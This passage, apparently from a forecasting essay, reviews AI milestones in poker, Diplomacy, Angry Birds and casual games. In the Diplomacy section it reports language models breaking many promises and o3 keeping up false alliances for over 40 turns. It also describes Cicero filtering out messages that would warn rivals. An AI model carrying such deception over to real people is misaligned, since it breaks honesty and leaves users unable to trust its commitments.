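| Five copies of Pluribus against one professional, 2019 | 10,000 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 12,400 |

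The margin for Libratus is a rough estimate from the published significance level (p = 0.0002). The margin for Claudico assumes that luck had the same effect per hand in both matches. DeepStack's core hours leave out some work done on graphics cards. Pluribus's margins are about twice the published standard errors.

Pluribus's win was the least certain of the three. Facebook AI, where Brown worked by then, says professionals regard the margin as decisive, but in the main experiment the 95% range just includes zero. Brown and Sandholm used a one-sided test, which checks only whether Pluribus was winning, and got p = 0.028. The second experiment also favoured Pluribus, and together the two are fairly convincing.

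The computing figures don't fit well with Moravec's belief that progress depends mainly on hardware. Six-player poker is harder in theory than the two-player game, but Pluribus needed about a two-thousandth of Libratus's computing, mostly because its algorithms were better. Such algorithms have also become easier to obtain. *DecisionHoldem* (2022) describes an open-source program for the two-player game that beat Slumbot, a strong public program, and a public version of DeepStack.

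### Whether Pluribus met the World Series milestone

The judges who graded the 2016 survey's World Series of Poker milestone as met had two good reasons, even though Pluribus never entered the event. Fortune (2019) reports that most tournaments use six-player no-limit hold'em, the version Pluribus played, and that it beat players including Ferguson and Greg Merson, both former winners of the World Series Main Event.

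Saying that Pluribus "beat" either man individually is a bit strong. Merson was one of the 13 professionals in the main test, which measured only how Pluribus did against the whole group. Ferguson lost 2.5 big blinds per 100 hands, but with a standard error of 2.0, that could easily be luck. A tournament also differs from the tests because players carry their chips from one hand to the next, the forced bets rise, and anyone who runs out of chips is eliminated. A player therefore sometimes has to protect a small stack instead of maximising average winnings.

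But the survey asked only whether a leading laboratory could build such a program within a year. If $144 of computing was enough to beat a table of elite professionals, a leading laboratory could probably have adapted the program to tournaments. And because tournaments involve so much luck, "well enough to win" can't require much more than playing at the level of past champions. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist who was not involved in the work, called it "certainly a notable milestone" in Scientific American's *Humans Fold*.

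### Games that strain the structural view

StarCraft II has exact rules, a fast simulator, a clear winner and unlimited self-play, yet whether programs have matched its best players is still disputed. Brown and Sandholm say that programs beat top players at StarCraft II and Dota 2, a game between two teams of five, but that people learned to beat the programs with more practice against them. They suggest that the training methods weren't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium and so left weaknesses for people to find. This explanation is plausible, though Brown and Sandholm have an interest in it as poker researchers. It implies that a program can beat the best players in a match without having mastered the game.

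Bridge is harder to explain. Its rules and scoring are exact, and a computer can simulate a deal almost instantly, but there seems to have been no match at the full game, bidding included, comparable to Libratus's. The obvious difference is the partnership. Brown and Sandholm count Dota 2 as a two-player game because teammates share a goal and can communicate freely. Bridge partners share a goal too, but they can't see each other's cards and can exchange information only through their bids and the cards they play, so a two-player equilibrium doesn't transfer directly. Two copies of a program might also develop a private bidding language, but the rules require partners to explain their system to their opponents. Or perhaps bridge has attracted fewer researchers and less money than poker, in which case its structure isn't the reason.

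Montezuma's Revenge poses a different problem. Even with a perfect simulator, a clear score helps little if a program almost never earns points, as Bellemare and colleagues found with their search method.

A fast, exact simulator may not be necessary either. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned its own model of each game and used it to plan. The comment on *Planning in LLMs* points out that a learned model might miss an important rule of Go, but occasional real games would correct it. So MuZero still needed real games to practise on, though it could search without a simulator.

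A defender can account for these cases by adding the conditions that rewards are frequent, that no partners have to communicate through their moves, and that the training method reaches an equilibrium. These conditions are reasonable, but each comes from a game that had already failed to fit the view. Each added condition also makes the view harder to disprove with a new game.

### Whether anyone could have used it beforehand

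The relevant facts about Go and poker were known long before AI mastered either game, but people drew different conclusions from them. Levy expected AI to master Go late because the game has so many possible moves. Hassabis later listed a massive search space among the things that make a problem suitable for AI. His view is defensible because learned judgement is most useful where plain search fails. But a forecaster without a method like AlphaGo's had good reason to agree with Levy.

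Hidden information also misled people about poker. According to GeekWire, people once expected games like poker to be tough for machine learning, but the program Polaris beat a team of professionals at two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes in 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. That version of poker has only about 10^14 decision points. Programs needed a different method to handle hidden information, but the game's size seems to have had more effect on when they succeeded.

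The people who forecast poker best relied on the rate of progress and didn't need a theory about which games are easy for machines. After the match with Claudico, Les said that the program had improved hugely over its predecessor in eight months, and Spice and Watts inferred that it might need only another year to become clearly better than the professionals. Sandholm expected to win soon because his team already had ideas for improving the algorithms. Libratus won 20 months after the Claudico match.

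The eight game milestones of 2016 allow a rough test of the structural view. Three of them (winning at poker, beating the best StarCraft II players and beating professional testers at all Atari games) have exact rules, a fast simulator, a clear score and no limit on practice. Of the other five, three limit practice, explaining moves has no clear score, and contest programs for Angry Birds had no access to its simulator. The structural view therefore predicts that the first three milestones come before the other five, but it doesn't predict the order within either group.

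By Levermore's grading, with ties counted as half, this division gets 8 of the 13 known pairs right (0.62), the same as the researchers' median forecasts. If StarCraft counts as met in 2019 and Atari in 2020, it gets 18.5 of 22 right (0.84), compared with 0.59 for the researchers. The structural view therefore did better than the researchers only if both disputed milestones count as met, and even the higher score is less impressive because the division was made with hindsight.

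The division is at least simple, and a forecaster could have made it in 2016 from the wording of the questions and some knowledge of the Angry Birds contest. The division would have put Angry Birds in the later group, but the researchers expected it to come second, just after poker.

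## Whether Diplomacy has been mastered

Diplomacy is a good test of the structural view because nobody wins without help from other players, and a program that practises against copies of itself can't learn from them how people give that help. In Go or two-player poker, talking can't help both sides at once, so a program can ignore it. A Diplomacy player has to earn trust from six rivals who write their orders in secret and may break any promise.

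Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues built Meta's program Cicero and describe it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game. Players use many such messages to agree on exact moves, so one misunderstanding can ruin a joint attack.

### Why self-play fails with human partners

Researchers have written Diplomacy programs since the 1980s. The early ones used hand-written reasoning and negotiated through fixed proposals, such as an alliance or a particular order. In 2019 a group led by Philip Paquette trained a neural network to imitate the moves in about 150,000 human games, and it was far stronger than the hand-written programs. That network and the programs that DeepMind and Meta built over the next three years played only "gunboat" Diplomacy, the version without negotiation.

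The guarantee that self-play offers in two-player poker no longer holds when players need partners. Suppose two allies can attack a third player from the left or the right, and the attack works only if both choose the same side. A program trained with copies of itself may learn to choose the left when human players expect the right. It will then play badly with people even though it plays perfectly with its copies, and more self-play won't fix this.

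Meta's researchers had this problem even when players couldn't talk. One of their self-play programs was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several people, because it hadn't learned what human allies expect. Language makes the problem worse, since programs that learn to talk only to each other tend to develop codes that people can't read. Pluribus learned six-player poker from self-play alone, but Bakhtin and colleagues suggest this worked because poker players have few chances to cooperate.

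### How Cicero chooses its moves and messages

Cicero starts from human games. The website webDiplomacy supplied records of 125,261 games, about 40,000 of them with conversations, which contained 12.9 million messages. From these a model learned to predict each player's moves from the board and the conversation so far. Imitation alone is unreliable, because the model also picks up accidental links between what people write and what they do. Cicero therefore combines the imitation model's predictions with an estimate of how good each move is for the player making it:

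probability of a move ∝ (its probability in human play) × exp(its expected value ÷ λ)

The number λ sets how closely the prediction follows human habits. Suppose people attack 20% of the time and hold 80% of the time, and attacking is worth 0.1 more than holding. With λ = 1, the predicted chance of an attack is 22%. With λ = 0.1 it is 40%, and with λ = 0.01 it is over 99.9%. The value of each move depends on what the other players do, so Cicero repeats the calculation many times and averages the results. Its value estimates come from self-play that is also kept close to human habits, so that the program doesn't learn conventions no person would follow.

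Cicero then picks the move that does best against these predictions. For this step λ is only 0.003, so Cicero is fairly free to depart from what people usually do.

Other players' messages can change Cicero's plan. In one example, Cicero is playing France and proposes a truce to England, which it is fighting. If England agrees, Cicero estimates an 85% chance that England will withdraw, and it pulls back its own forces. If England answers with hostility, Cicero attacks. If England agrees only on condition that France leave two important provinces, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies on the coast, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

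Cicero bases its messages on its plan. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, small by today's standards, learned from the human games to write messages that fit a given set of moves for the sender and the recipient. During play, the planner supplies those moves. It gives the moves Cicero intends to make, which keeps the messages largely honest. For the recipient, it chooses whichever plausible move would help Cicero most. If that move is support for an attack on Bulgaria, the message may ask for it.

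Several filters check each message before Cicero sends it. Sixteen classifiers check for nonsense, and together caught 83% of it in a small test. Another filter removes messages that contradict the plan. A third filter estimates how the other players would respond and removes messages that would hurt Cicero, such as by warning a neighbour of an attack. Diplomacy experts read unfiltered messages from 126 situations. They found 93% consistent with the plan and 87% consistent with the board, but rated only 37% as notably good compared with an average player's.

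### The forty online games

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who didn't know one of their opponents was a program. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

Cicero's average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its opponents. In this league, a player with 18 supply centres gets the whole score. Otherwise, the players share it in proportion to the square of the number of centres each holds when the game ends. The seven scores add up to 100%, so equal players would average 14.3%. Cicero's lead is large, but "more than twice the average score" makes it sound slightly larger than it is, because every point Cicero gains comes out of its opponents' scores.

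Cicero's results don't show that AI has mastered Diplomacy, although *Science*, which published the paper, headed its summary "AI masters Diplomacy". Cicero played whoever joined the league, and nobody arranged a match against the world's best players, as DeepMind did for Go. Games ended no later than the game year 1908, and players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect the time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes and expect longer negotiations to be harder for it. Cicero also plans its messages only around the current turn's moves, ignoring how they might affect its relationships over the rest of the game.

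Cicero may also have done better because its opponents didn't know it was a program. In Meta's earlier experiments without talk, some players said they had tried to work out which player was the program so they could attack it. The league therefore shows that Cicero could beat most regular players at a fast form of the game when they took it for a person.

### How much of the success came from talk

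We can't tell from a high score whether Cicero won through its moves or its messages. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate the two with 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. This time the players knew that programs were taking part.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance. With equal chances, 20 or more wins would occur in only about one in a hundred such experiments, so Cicero was very probably the better player. Per seat, it won about three and a half times as often as the human players did. It also finished with more supply centres on average whichever country it played, though the difference ranged from 0.2 for Italy to 6.9 for Austria. Wongkamjan and colleagues say it beat some top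 players. The human players, however, had the extra burden of labelling messages as true or false during ten-minute turns.

To measure persuasion, the researchers asked each person to enter their intended moves before any talk. They counted persuasion as successful if another player then suggested a different move and the person made it. For Cicero's intended moves, they used the plan it had already computed. A program translated the messages into moves, and about 81% of the cases it identified as persuasion were correct.

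| Who tried to persuade whom | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% |

People and Cicero tried to persuade at about the same rate, in roughly 8% of their messages, but people succeeded about twice as often with other people. Players also took 14.4% of Cicero's messages for lies, compared with 7.1% of those from people, even though Cicero broke its commitments less often than people did. They may have distrusted any player they suspected of being a program, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which player was one.

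The persuasion measure may also understate Cicero's skill. A suggestion can't count as successful persuasion if the recipient already intended to follow it, and Cicero tends to suggest moves the recipient is likely to make anyway. This could be good diplomacy, since it avoids asking allies for things they will refuse, but it would lower Cicero's measured success rate.

In a separate experiment, copies of Cicero played 180 games against each other, and only three of the seven players in each game could send messages. Depending on the game, the messages were ordinary conversation, statements about moves only, or random lines from old games. Statements about moves did best, but they brought only 0.2 more supply centres than random lines (95% range −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia brought 2.8 more. Messages evidently add little when every player is Cicero, but they might help more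 against people, because copies of one program can already predict each other well.

### General-purpose language models at Diplomacy

The language models of 2025 write much more fluently than Cicero, and they can play Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) gave them the board as text and a list of legal moves. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Each turn included three rounds of negotiation, and games ended by the in-game year 1925 at the latest.

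Models score points for survival, supply centres and early wins. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 points and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 second with 40.6, a gap too small to show which is better. The weakest model scored 29.4. Surviving to 1925 seems to be worth 25 points, so o3's score corresponds to about 16 centres and the weakest model's to four or five. But the game engine rejected 6–14% of the models' orders as invalid, and a competent human player would rarely submit an invalid order.

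o3 doesn't seem to have won by negotiating better. When Duffy and colleagues repeated the games without conversation, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, compared with 0.65 with conversation. They suggest that good relations made o3 less likely to take territory from friendly powers. The difference between the two margins may be partly chance.

The models also broke many promises. In eight games per model, the rate ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi-K2, as judged by another language model. Some of these apparent betrayals were probably mistakes, because the promises broken most often included promises of support, and models often get support orders wrong. Xataka On did describe o3 as "Machiavellian" after a series of public games in which it kept up false alliances for more than 40 turns, but Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone even when that meant losing.

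Training a language model specifically for Diplomacy improves its moves. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a model trained for the game without talk. It played one seat against six copies of earlier programs, including Cicero with its search switched off, and took 23.0% of the score, compared with an equal share of 14.3%. There is little evidence about later general-purpose models. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena*, an undated list, puts Gemini 3 Pro at 60%, o3 at 58% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 57%, but doesn't explain what the percentages measure. Nobody seems to have published a test of any of these models against people at the full game, so Cicero remains the best evidence.

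### Which part of the game fell

If Cicero's success in 2022 came mostly from planning, AI had still not mastered persuasion, which people find the most human part of Diplomacy. Cicero was better than most people at choosing moves but worse at changing someone's mind. Moravec would have expected this, but the structural view explains it equally well, because a program can practise moves in a simulator but can learn what persuades people only by talking to them or studying their conversations. Cicero's result is weak evidence of how persuasive today's much larger language models would be.

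There is a good case against separating planning so neatly from the human side of the game. Cicero's planner worked because it predicted what people would do after a particular conversation, including when they might break their word. Meta's self-play program lacked this knowledge and did badly with human partners. Knowing whom to believe is a large part of what people mean by diplomacy, even if Cicero learned it from statistics.

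Talk also seems to matter in games between people. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label eight tactics, such as proposing moves, building rapport and apologising, in about 4,000 human games. All eight correlated weakly with gains in supply centres (0.13 to 0.24). Winners used the tactics more than losers did, even when both held the same number of centres. The tactics may not have caused the gains, though, because a player whose plans are going well has more to discuss with allies.

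Markus Zijlstra, a Diplomacy expert, offers some support for both sides, though he worked on Cicero and so is not an independent source. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that he observed that Cicero learned to exploit features of the negotiation phase. But he admired Diplodocus, Meta's program for the version of the game without negotiation, which played Germany as a naval power instead of relying on armies and gave him ideas for his own play.

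The most direct test would be to restrict what Cicero can say in games against people and see whether it still wins. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned five to ten such games, with Cicero sending only messages about moves. Even ten games would be too few to detect anything but a large effect. Cicero could also still arrange joint attacks by discussing moves, so the experiment would also need a version that sends no messages.

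## Whether Angry Birds was hard or neglected

DeepMind and Meta both built Diplomacy programs, but no leading AI laboratory seems to have made a serious attempt at Angry Birds. Most Angry Birds programs came from universities, and some began as student projects. The game may have gone unmastered for so long because it is hard for machines, since a small error in predicting how a tower falls can change the whole outcome. Or perhaps nobody with enough money and staff tried, in which case nobody tested the forecast that a laboratory could build a winning program by 2020.

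### How the contest works

The yearly AIBIRDS contest began in Sydney in 2012. The Leader's *In the wild world of Angry Birds man triumphs over machine* reports that the teams had five weeks to write their programs. Renz counted 36 teams from 16 countries over the first three contests.

Stephenson and colleagues describe the format the contest had settled into by 2017. In each round, the programs had 30 minutes to play eight new levels, in any order and as often as they liked. A program's score was the sum of its best results on the levels it solved. Each program ran on a computer with no internet access and could only request screenshots and send shots. The weakest programs dropped out after each round, and the best four then played four more levels against human volunteers.

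Programs could replay levels, so they could use the game itself as a kind of simulator. But it ran at normal speed, and 30 minutes for eight levels left them less than four minutes per level on average.

### One shot, step by step

A program starts with a screenshot of 840 by 480 pixels. The organisers' vision module turns it into a list of objects, with the type, material, size and approximate outline of each. Some teams wrote their own vision module, and their programs occasionally missed a pig or a bird and got stuck.

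Next, the program works out how the objects hold each other up. The organisers supply a function that finds the blocks supporting a given block, and another that checks whether something stands between the sling and a pig. A program can use these to find a weak point, such as a wooden post under a stone roof.

The program then has to predict what each possible shot would do. Most of the 2017 programs used rules of thumb, such as aiming at round stones high above the ground because they may roll onto pigs. The French program IHSEV and the European program Angry-HEX instead each rebuilt the level in its own physics simulator and tested shots there.

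Choosing the angle is the easy part. If the target is as high as the sling, the launch angle θ must satisfy

sin 2θ = gx / v²

where x is the distance to the target, v is the bird's speed and g is the strength of gravity. If the right-hand side is 0.6, both 18° and 72° work, so the bird can take a low path or a high one. The organisers' trajectory module calculates both. The program must also decide when to tap the screen. Nearly all the 2017 programs tapped at a fixed point in the flight, and only IHSEV successfully compared different times.

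The last step is planning for later birds, which most programs skipped. One quarter-final level had a pig under stone blocks that rested on wooden supports. A player had to break the supports with the first bird so that the stones fell, then hit the exposed pig with the second. Stephenson and colleagues say that people see this easily, but none of the programs solved the level.

### The programs of 2017

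The winner, Eagle's Wing, came from the University of Alberta and the company Zazzle. It chose among five rules of thumb, using a statistical model trained on a few practice levels to estimate which would work best. The table compares it with five other entrants and with the Naive agent, a simple program the organisers gave every team as a starting point. The Naive agent picks a pig at random and fires at it along the low or high path.

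| Program | How it chose shots | Points on 42 known levels | Place in contest | Points against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle's Wing | Five rules of thumb | 1,838,470 | 1st | 43,830 |
| IHSEV | Its own simulator | 1,429,280 | 2nd | 71,020 |
| Angry-HEX | Logical rules and its own simulator | 1,534,160 | 3rd | 22,920 |
| PlanA+ | What blocks the path to each pig | 1,576,200 | 4th | 73,540 |
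| Datalab | Four rules of thumb | 2,007,850 | 7th | Did not qualify |
| AngryBNU | Deep learning | 1,382,540 | 10th | Did not qualify |
| Naive | Random pig | 1,439,660 | Not entered | Not entered |

On the 42 known levels, which the teams could practise on beforehand, the Naive agent outscored six of the ten entrants, including BamBirds, the previous year's winner. The conditions favoured the Naive agent, because these were early levels of the original game and two hours for each set of 21 gave a random shooter plenty of chances. Still, a chess or Go program that lost to random play would not have reached a tournament.

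The final places partly reflect luck. Datalab did best in the qualifying round, then came seventh in the quarter-finals and was eliminated. IHSEV lost the final to Eagle's Wing by 275,110 points to 355,700, but scored about 5% more than Eagle's Wing over all four rounds. Although its simulator was often wrong, IHSEV was the best method in the competition by total score.

Simulating shots also took time. Stephenson and colleagues cite an analysis of the 2016 entrants in which programs that took longer over each shot tended to score lower. They suggest that the faster programs scored higher because they made more attempts. If so, trying a shot in the real game was more useful than testing it in an unreliable simulator.

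### Results from 2013 to 2021

Programs were catching up with people until 2017. The table lists the results of the finals and the share of human volunteers who beat the best program. Dashes mark figures that neither the organisers nor the teams reported.

| Year | Winning program | Score in the final | People who beat the best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | — | — | Half |
| 2014 | Datalab | — | A third |
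| 2015 | Datalab | — | At most an eighth |
| 2016 | BamBirds | 451,250 to 288,720 | At most an eighth |
| 2017 | Eagle's Wing | 355,700 to 275,110 | 44 of 45 |
| 2018 | Eagle's Wing | — | — |
| 2019 | BamBirds | — | — |
| 2021 (apparently) | Agent X | — | — |

The 2016 score comes from University of Bamberg's *BamBirds win AI-Birds Competition!*, which credits the victory to a students' project and "maybe some luck".

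The organisers were largely responsible for the programs' collapse in 2017. Stephenson and colleagues write that they made the levels for the human match much more complex and difficult that year "to up the stakes". This explains much of why programs ranked above most people in 2014 but below nearly all of them three years later. The best human score came from Sebastian Rudolph, a researcher in Dresden. TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference* congratulated him on "saving the honour of mankind".

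The researchers who answered the survey in mid-2016 could have known the results up to 2015. Over two years, the share of volunteers who beat the best program had fallen from a half to an eighth or less. Anyone who extended that trend might reasonably have expected programs to pass the best players within a few years. But the conference volunteers were not the world's best players, and the trend depended on the organisers keeping the levels the same.

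In the 2017 report, the organisers called the forecast "a severe underestimation" of the problem and recommended that future contests include levels designed to be hard for programs but easy for people. Such levels help researchers see what programs can't do, but a program's score on them is a poor measure of how it would do on ordinary levels. Some of the human lead after 2017 may therefore come from how the organisers chose the levels.

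The organisers sounded more hopeful two years later, when Renz, Ge and colleagues (2019) asked in *AI meets Angry Birds* whether AI could surpass people that year. BamBirds, the team that won the 2019 contest, thought it would still take some time to beat human champions, according to the University of Bamberg's *BamBirds win AI Birds Challenge!* The university's *BamBirds Flying High* reports that in 2018 the team won its semi-final by 427,420 points to 281,560, then lost to Eagle's Wing.

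The most recent final with a published result seems to be the one reported in the University of Bamberg's *BamBirds are vice champions*. The notice is undated but mentions the 2022 contest as upcoming, so the final was probably in 2021. Daniel Lutalo of the Australian National University won with Agent X, which he made by finding and fixing a weakness in the previous BamBirds' open-source code. The Bamberg team kept working after that, and a university results page lists versions of BamBirds numbered up to 23.1. The 23 may stand for 2023, since the same page labels programs from 2015 and 2017 as v15 and v17, but it doesn't show that a contest took place that year.

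### Why the deep learning programs did poorly

Deep learning had transformed Go and Atari by 2017, but it did badly at Angry Birds. *Angry AI Birds* (2022), a blog post, quotes the competition's organisers as saying that no deep-learning program had ever reached the semi-finals.

AngryBNU, from Beijing Normal University, used one network to propose a shot and another to estimate how good the shot was. It scored no points in the 2017 contest. Stephenson and colleagues blame overfitting, meaning that the program learned the practice levels too closely to cope with new ones. Overfitting can't fully explain the result, because an overfitted program should have excelled on the practice levels, and AngryBNU scored slightly less on them than the Naive agent. It had apparently not learned much about those levels. A score of zero over 16 new levels suggests that something may have broken.

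The other learning program of 2017, Vale Fina 007 from the Technical University of Crete, did better, finishing sixth. It learned from hand-written descriptions of the objects instead of raw pixels.

A later deep learning program surpassed four expert players on some levels, but it fell short of them on total score over the first 21 levels of the original game. It had particular trouble with level 18. The program used deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the long-run value of each possible action and the program picks the action with the highest estimate. According to GamesBeat, the team collected more than 115,000 screenshots from those 21 levels and also tested the program on ten levels it hadn't seen.

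The comparison with the experts used the levels the program had trained on, so it is weak evidence of how well the program plays new ones. The ten unseen levels came from the same part of the game, so they were a mild test. The program also entered the 2018 contest, but the organisers' account implies that it didn't reach the semi-finals. What it had learned evidently didn't carry over well enough for it to beat programs that relied on rules of thumb.

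The study also used much less training data than work on other games did. AlphaGo's value network alone learned from 30 million positions, about 260 times the number of screenshots in this study. The contest wasn't set up for large programs either. AngryBNU needed more memory than usual, so the organisers increased the memory in every contest computer from 4 gigabytes to 8.

### General-purpose models in 2025

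The vision-language models that *DeepPHY* tested in 2025 were built with far more computing power than any contest entrant, though nobody had trained them for this game. Xu and colleagues gave each model a screenshot, a list of the remaining birds and the history of its shots. The model returned an angle from 0 to 90 degrees and a power from 0 to 1, but didn't have to time the tap that triggers a bird's special ability in flight.

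| Player | Levels solved (of 34) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert human | 22 | 64.71% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14 | 41.18% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 12 | 35.29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 | 35.29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 32.35% |
| Random shots | 6 | 17.65% |

The best model scored exactly halfway between random play and the human. With only 34 levels, the eight-level gap between them is barely larger than luck could explain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also beat the newer Claude Opus 4 by three levels, which could well be luck.

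Xu and colleagues say the models failed mostly because they couldn't predict chain reactions. The models could sometimes hit an exposed pig, but seldom found the one block whose removal would bring down a tower. When a model did solve a level, it earned about as many stars as the human, so Xu and colleagues infer that the models can aim precisely but lack reliable physical intuition. This slightly overstates the models' precision, because they solved fewer levels than the human, presumably the easier ones, where stars are also easier to earn.

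These results don't show whether people still lead in late 2026, because all the models date from mid-2025 or earlier and played without practice.

Other physics puzzle games in the same study varied widely in difficulty, even for the same model. PHYRE, in which the player places a ball so that two objects end up touching, was also hard. Although the researchers cut the choices to 25 positions and five sizes, no model solved more than 23.1% of the puzzles within ten attempts. In I-PHYRE, where the player removes blocks at the right moments, o3 solved 81.67% within ten attempts.

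### The case that the game is hard

Collisions magnify small errors. If a program misjudges a block's position by one pixel and each collision triples the error, then after four collisions the error is 3⁴ = 81 pixels, almost a tenth of the width of the contest's screenshots. A program that measured three times as precisely could predict only one more collision before its error became that large. The factor of three is invented, but the error grows exponentially with any factor above one.

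This explains why IHSEV's simulator sometimes recommended foolish shots, but not why people do better, since they see the same screen and can't measure blocks to a fraction of a pixel. People probably choose shots that don't depend on exactly how the blocks fall. For example, if a player knocks out the wooden supports, the stones come down whichever way each one tumbles. So if the game is hard for programs, the hard part is more likely to be recognising which outcomes are reliable than making exact predictions.

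This version of the argument fits both the two-shot level that no program solved in 2017 and the failures in *DeepPHY*. It also fits the perception reading of Moravec's paradox, because judging how things will topple is an old human skill. But nobody had extensively trained the programs that failed in either case on falling towers.

### What a simulator would change

Giving programs the game's own simulator would be the most direct way to find out how much of the difficulty comes from predicting the physics. Renz argues that a program that knew all the physical properties could simulate well-chosen shots, then follow-up shots, and might find a solution that way. No contest has allowed programs to use the simulator.

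Suppose a program considers 180 launch angles and 20 tap times, or 3,600 possible shots per bird, and each simulation takes a tenth of a second.

| Birds | Sequences to try | Time on 1,000 processors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | Under a second |
| 2 | About 13 million | 22 minutes |
| 3 | About 47 billion | 54 days |

Trying all 3,600 × 3,600 pairs of shots in a two-bird Angry Birds level takes about 360 core hours, while Libratus used 25 million core hours for poker. A laboratory could therefore solve any two-bird level by brute force, provided that one of those pairs works.

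With three birds, the program would need a shortcut, such as keeping only the ten most promising positions after each shot. That would cut the work to 3,600 + 36,000 + 36,000 = 75,600 simulations, or about eight seconds on the same processors. But the shortcut would fail on the level where the player has to waste the blue bird, because a wasted bird leaves a position that looks no better than before. A program with perfect physics could still lose to a person on levels that require planning. Bellemare and colleagues' search method had the same trouble in Montezuma's Revenge, even though it used a perfect simulator.

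But an exact simulator would probably make ordinary levels much easier, so a good part of the difficulty comes from the rules of the contest. A Go program that had to work out from pictures how stones capture each other would also have struggled in 2016.

A well-funded team might not even have needed the game's own simulator. The blocks come in only three materials, wood, ice and stone, whose weight and slipperiness presumably stay the same from level to level. A program could fire a few thousand test shots and adjust its own simulator until its predictions matched the real results. IHSEV's team had proposed something like this, correcting the simulator whenever a shot turned out differently than expected, but hadn't implemented it by 2017. This would have improved the predictions without making them exact, because the errors in measuring positions would remain.

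### The case that the game was neglected

The strongest evidence that Angry Birds was neglected is how little effort it took to make progress. Renz reports that the two best teams of 2014 were both newcomers. Students won in 2016, and Agent X won after one person fixed a weakness in someone else's program. Newcomers would rarely win like that in a field where many experts had already tried everything obvious. By contrast, researchers had worked on Go for decades without mastering it before AlphaGo.

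Some of the obstacles were practical and had little to do with physics. The BamBirds team says on its code page that it can't share the game server for legal reasons. The original game isn't open source and ran only at normal speed, so nobody could easily train programs on it at scale. A free clone existed, and by 2017 programs could generate new levels for it automatically. Stephenson and colleagues thought training on such levels could dramatically improve the learning programs. MuZero later showed that enough training can make up for the lack of an exact simulator.

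Researchers with the necessary skills may have preferred puzzles they could run freely and at full speed to a commercial game with legal restrictions. Some laboratory researchers did work on physics puzzles, including Anton Bakhtin, who co-created PHYRE in 2019 and later helped build Cicero at Meta. Laboratories may also have avoided Angry Birds because it was hard. Companies like to announce victories, and a game without a self-play opponent or an open simulator offered a poor chance of one. However, DeepMind worked for years on Atari games in which its programs had scored nothing.

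Angry Birds could have been both neglected and hard for AI, and an experiment that nobody seems to have run could help separate the two explanations. A laboratory would train two programs on millions of generated levels, giving both of them screenshots but only the second the exact simulator. It would then test each against the best human players on new levels. If the first program beat the humans, the game had mainly been neglected. If only the second did, the obstacle was predicting the physics. If both lost, even with the second program's exact simulator, the obstacle would be planning several birds ahead.

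Until someone runs that experiment, neglect is the better explanation for the missed date, though not for every hard level. The survey question was what a leading laboratory could do within a year if it chose to, but the contest entries came from small teams with ordinary computers. Their programs rose from average to the top eighth of volunteers in two years, which suggests that a much larger effort would have gone further. It is much less certain that such an effort would have beaten the best players by 2020, because even the best programs of 2017 couldn't plan two shots that people found obvious.

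## Whether human difficulty predicts difficulty for general-purpose models

DeepMind built AlphaGo for Go and Carnegie Mellon built Libratus for poker, so comparing when AI mastered each game also means comparing two teams and two budgets. The general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026 allow a cleaner test. One model can attempt a hundred games that nobody trained it to play, and researchers can give people the same games for the same length of time. The scores should show whether the games people find hard are easy for the model.

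Calling these models "untrained" requires some caution, because they have learned from a large part of the internet. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that sets puzzles for AI, gives an example in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation's older puzzles represent colours as numbers. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 without explaining which number stood for which colour, the model's reasoning still referred to the right colours, so its training data had probably included many such puzzles.

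### A hundred popular games

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, based their test on games people already play. They took the top 100 games in each of five categories of Apple's App Store in 15 countries, and added 500 independent games from the online shop Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then rated how suitable each game was. A suitable game had to be playable within a few minutes, give a numerical score and need no special knowledge, which ruled out poker. Another language model wrote simplified copies of the 100 remaining games, and the researchers played and corrected the copies.

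This largely avoids the selection effect Narayanan described, because the games were chosen for their popularity with people, not for how well machines played them. But the list covers only quick, casual games and nothing like Go, which takes people years to master. It is therefore a much better test for games people find easy than for games they find hard.

Each of 106 people played ten of the games for two minutes per game. The seven models, all from 2025, couldn't react in real time, so the software paused the game every second while the model chose its next moves. The models could also keep notes. Ying and colleagues set the median human score in each game at 100 and averaged each model's scores with a geometric mean, the hundredth root of the scores multiplied together. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored highest, at about 8, but the differences among the top six models weren't statistically significant.

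A score of 8 makes the models look slightly worse than they were in a typical game. They got almost nowhere in 30–40% of the games and reached 10–30% of the human level in most of the others. Suppose a model scores 1 in a third of the games and 20 in the rest. Its geometric mean is

1^(1/3) × 20^(2/3) ≈ 7.4

although its ordinary average is 13.7. Ying and colleagues counted any score below 1 as 1. If they had counted the failures as 0.1 instead, the same model would have scored 3.4. The models lost badly on any of these measures, but the exact figure depends on how heavily total failures count.

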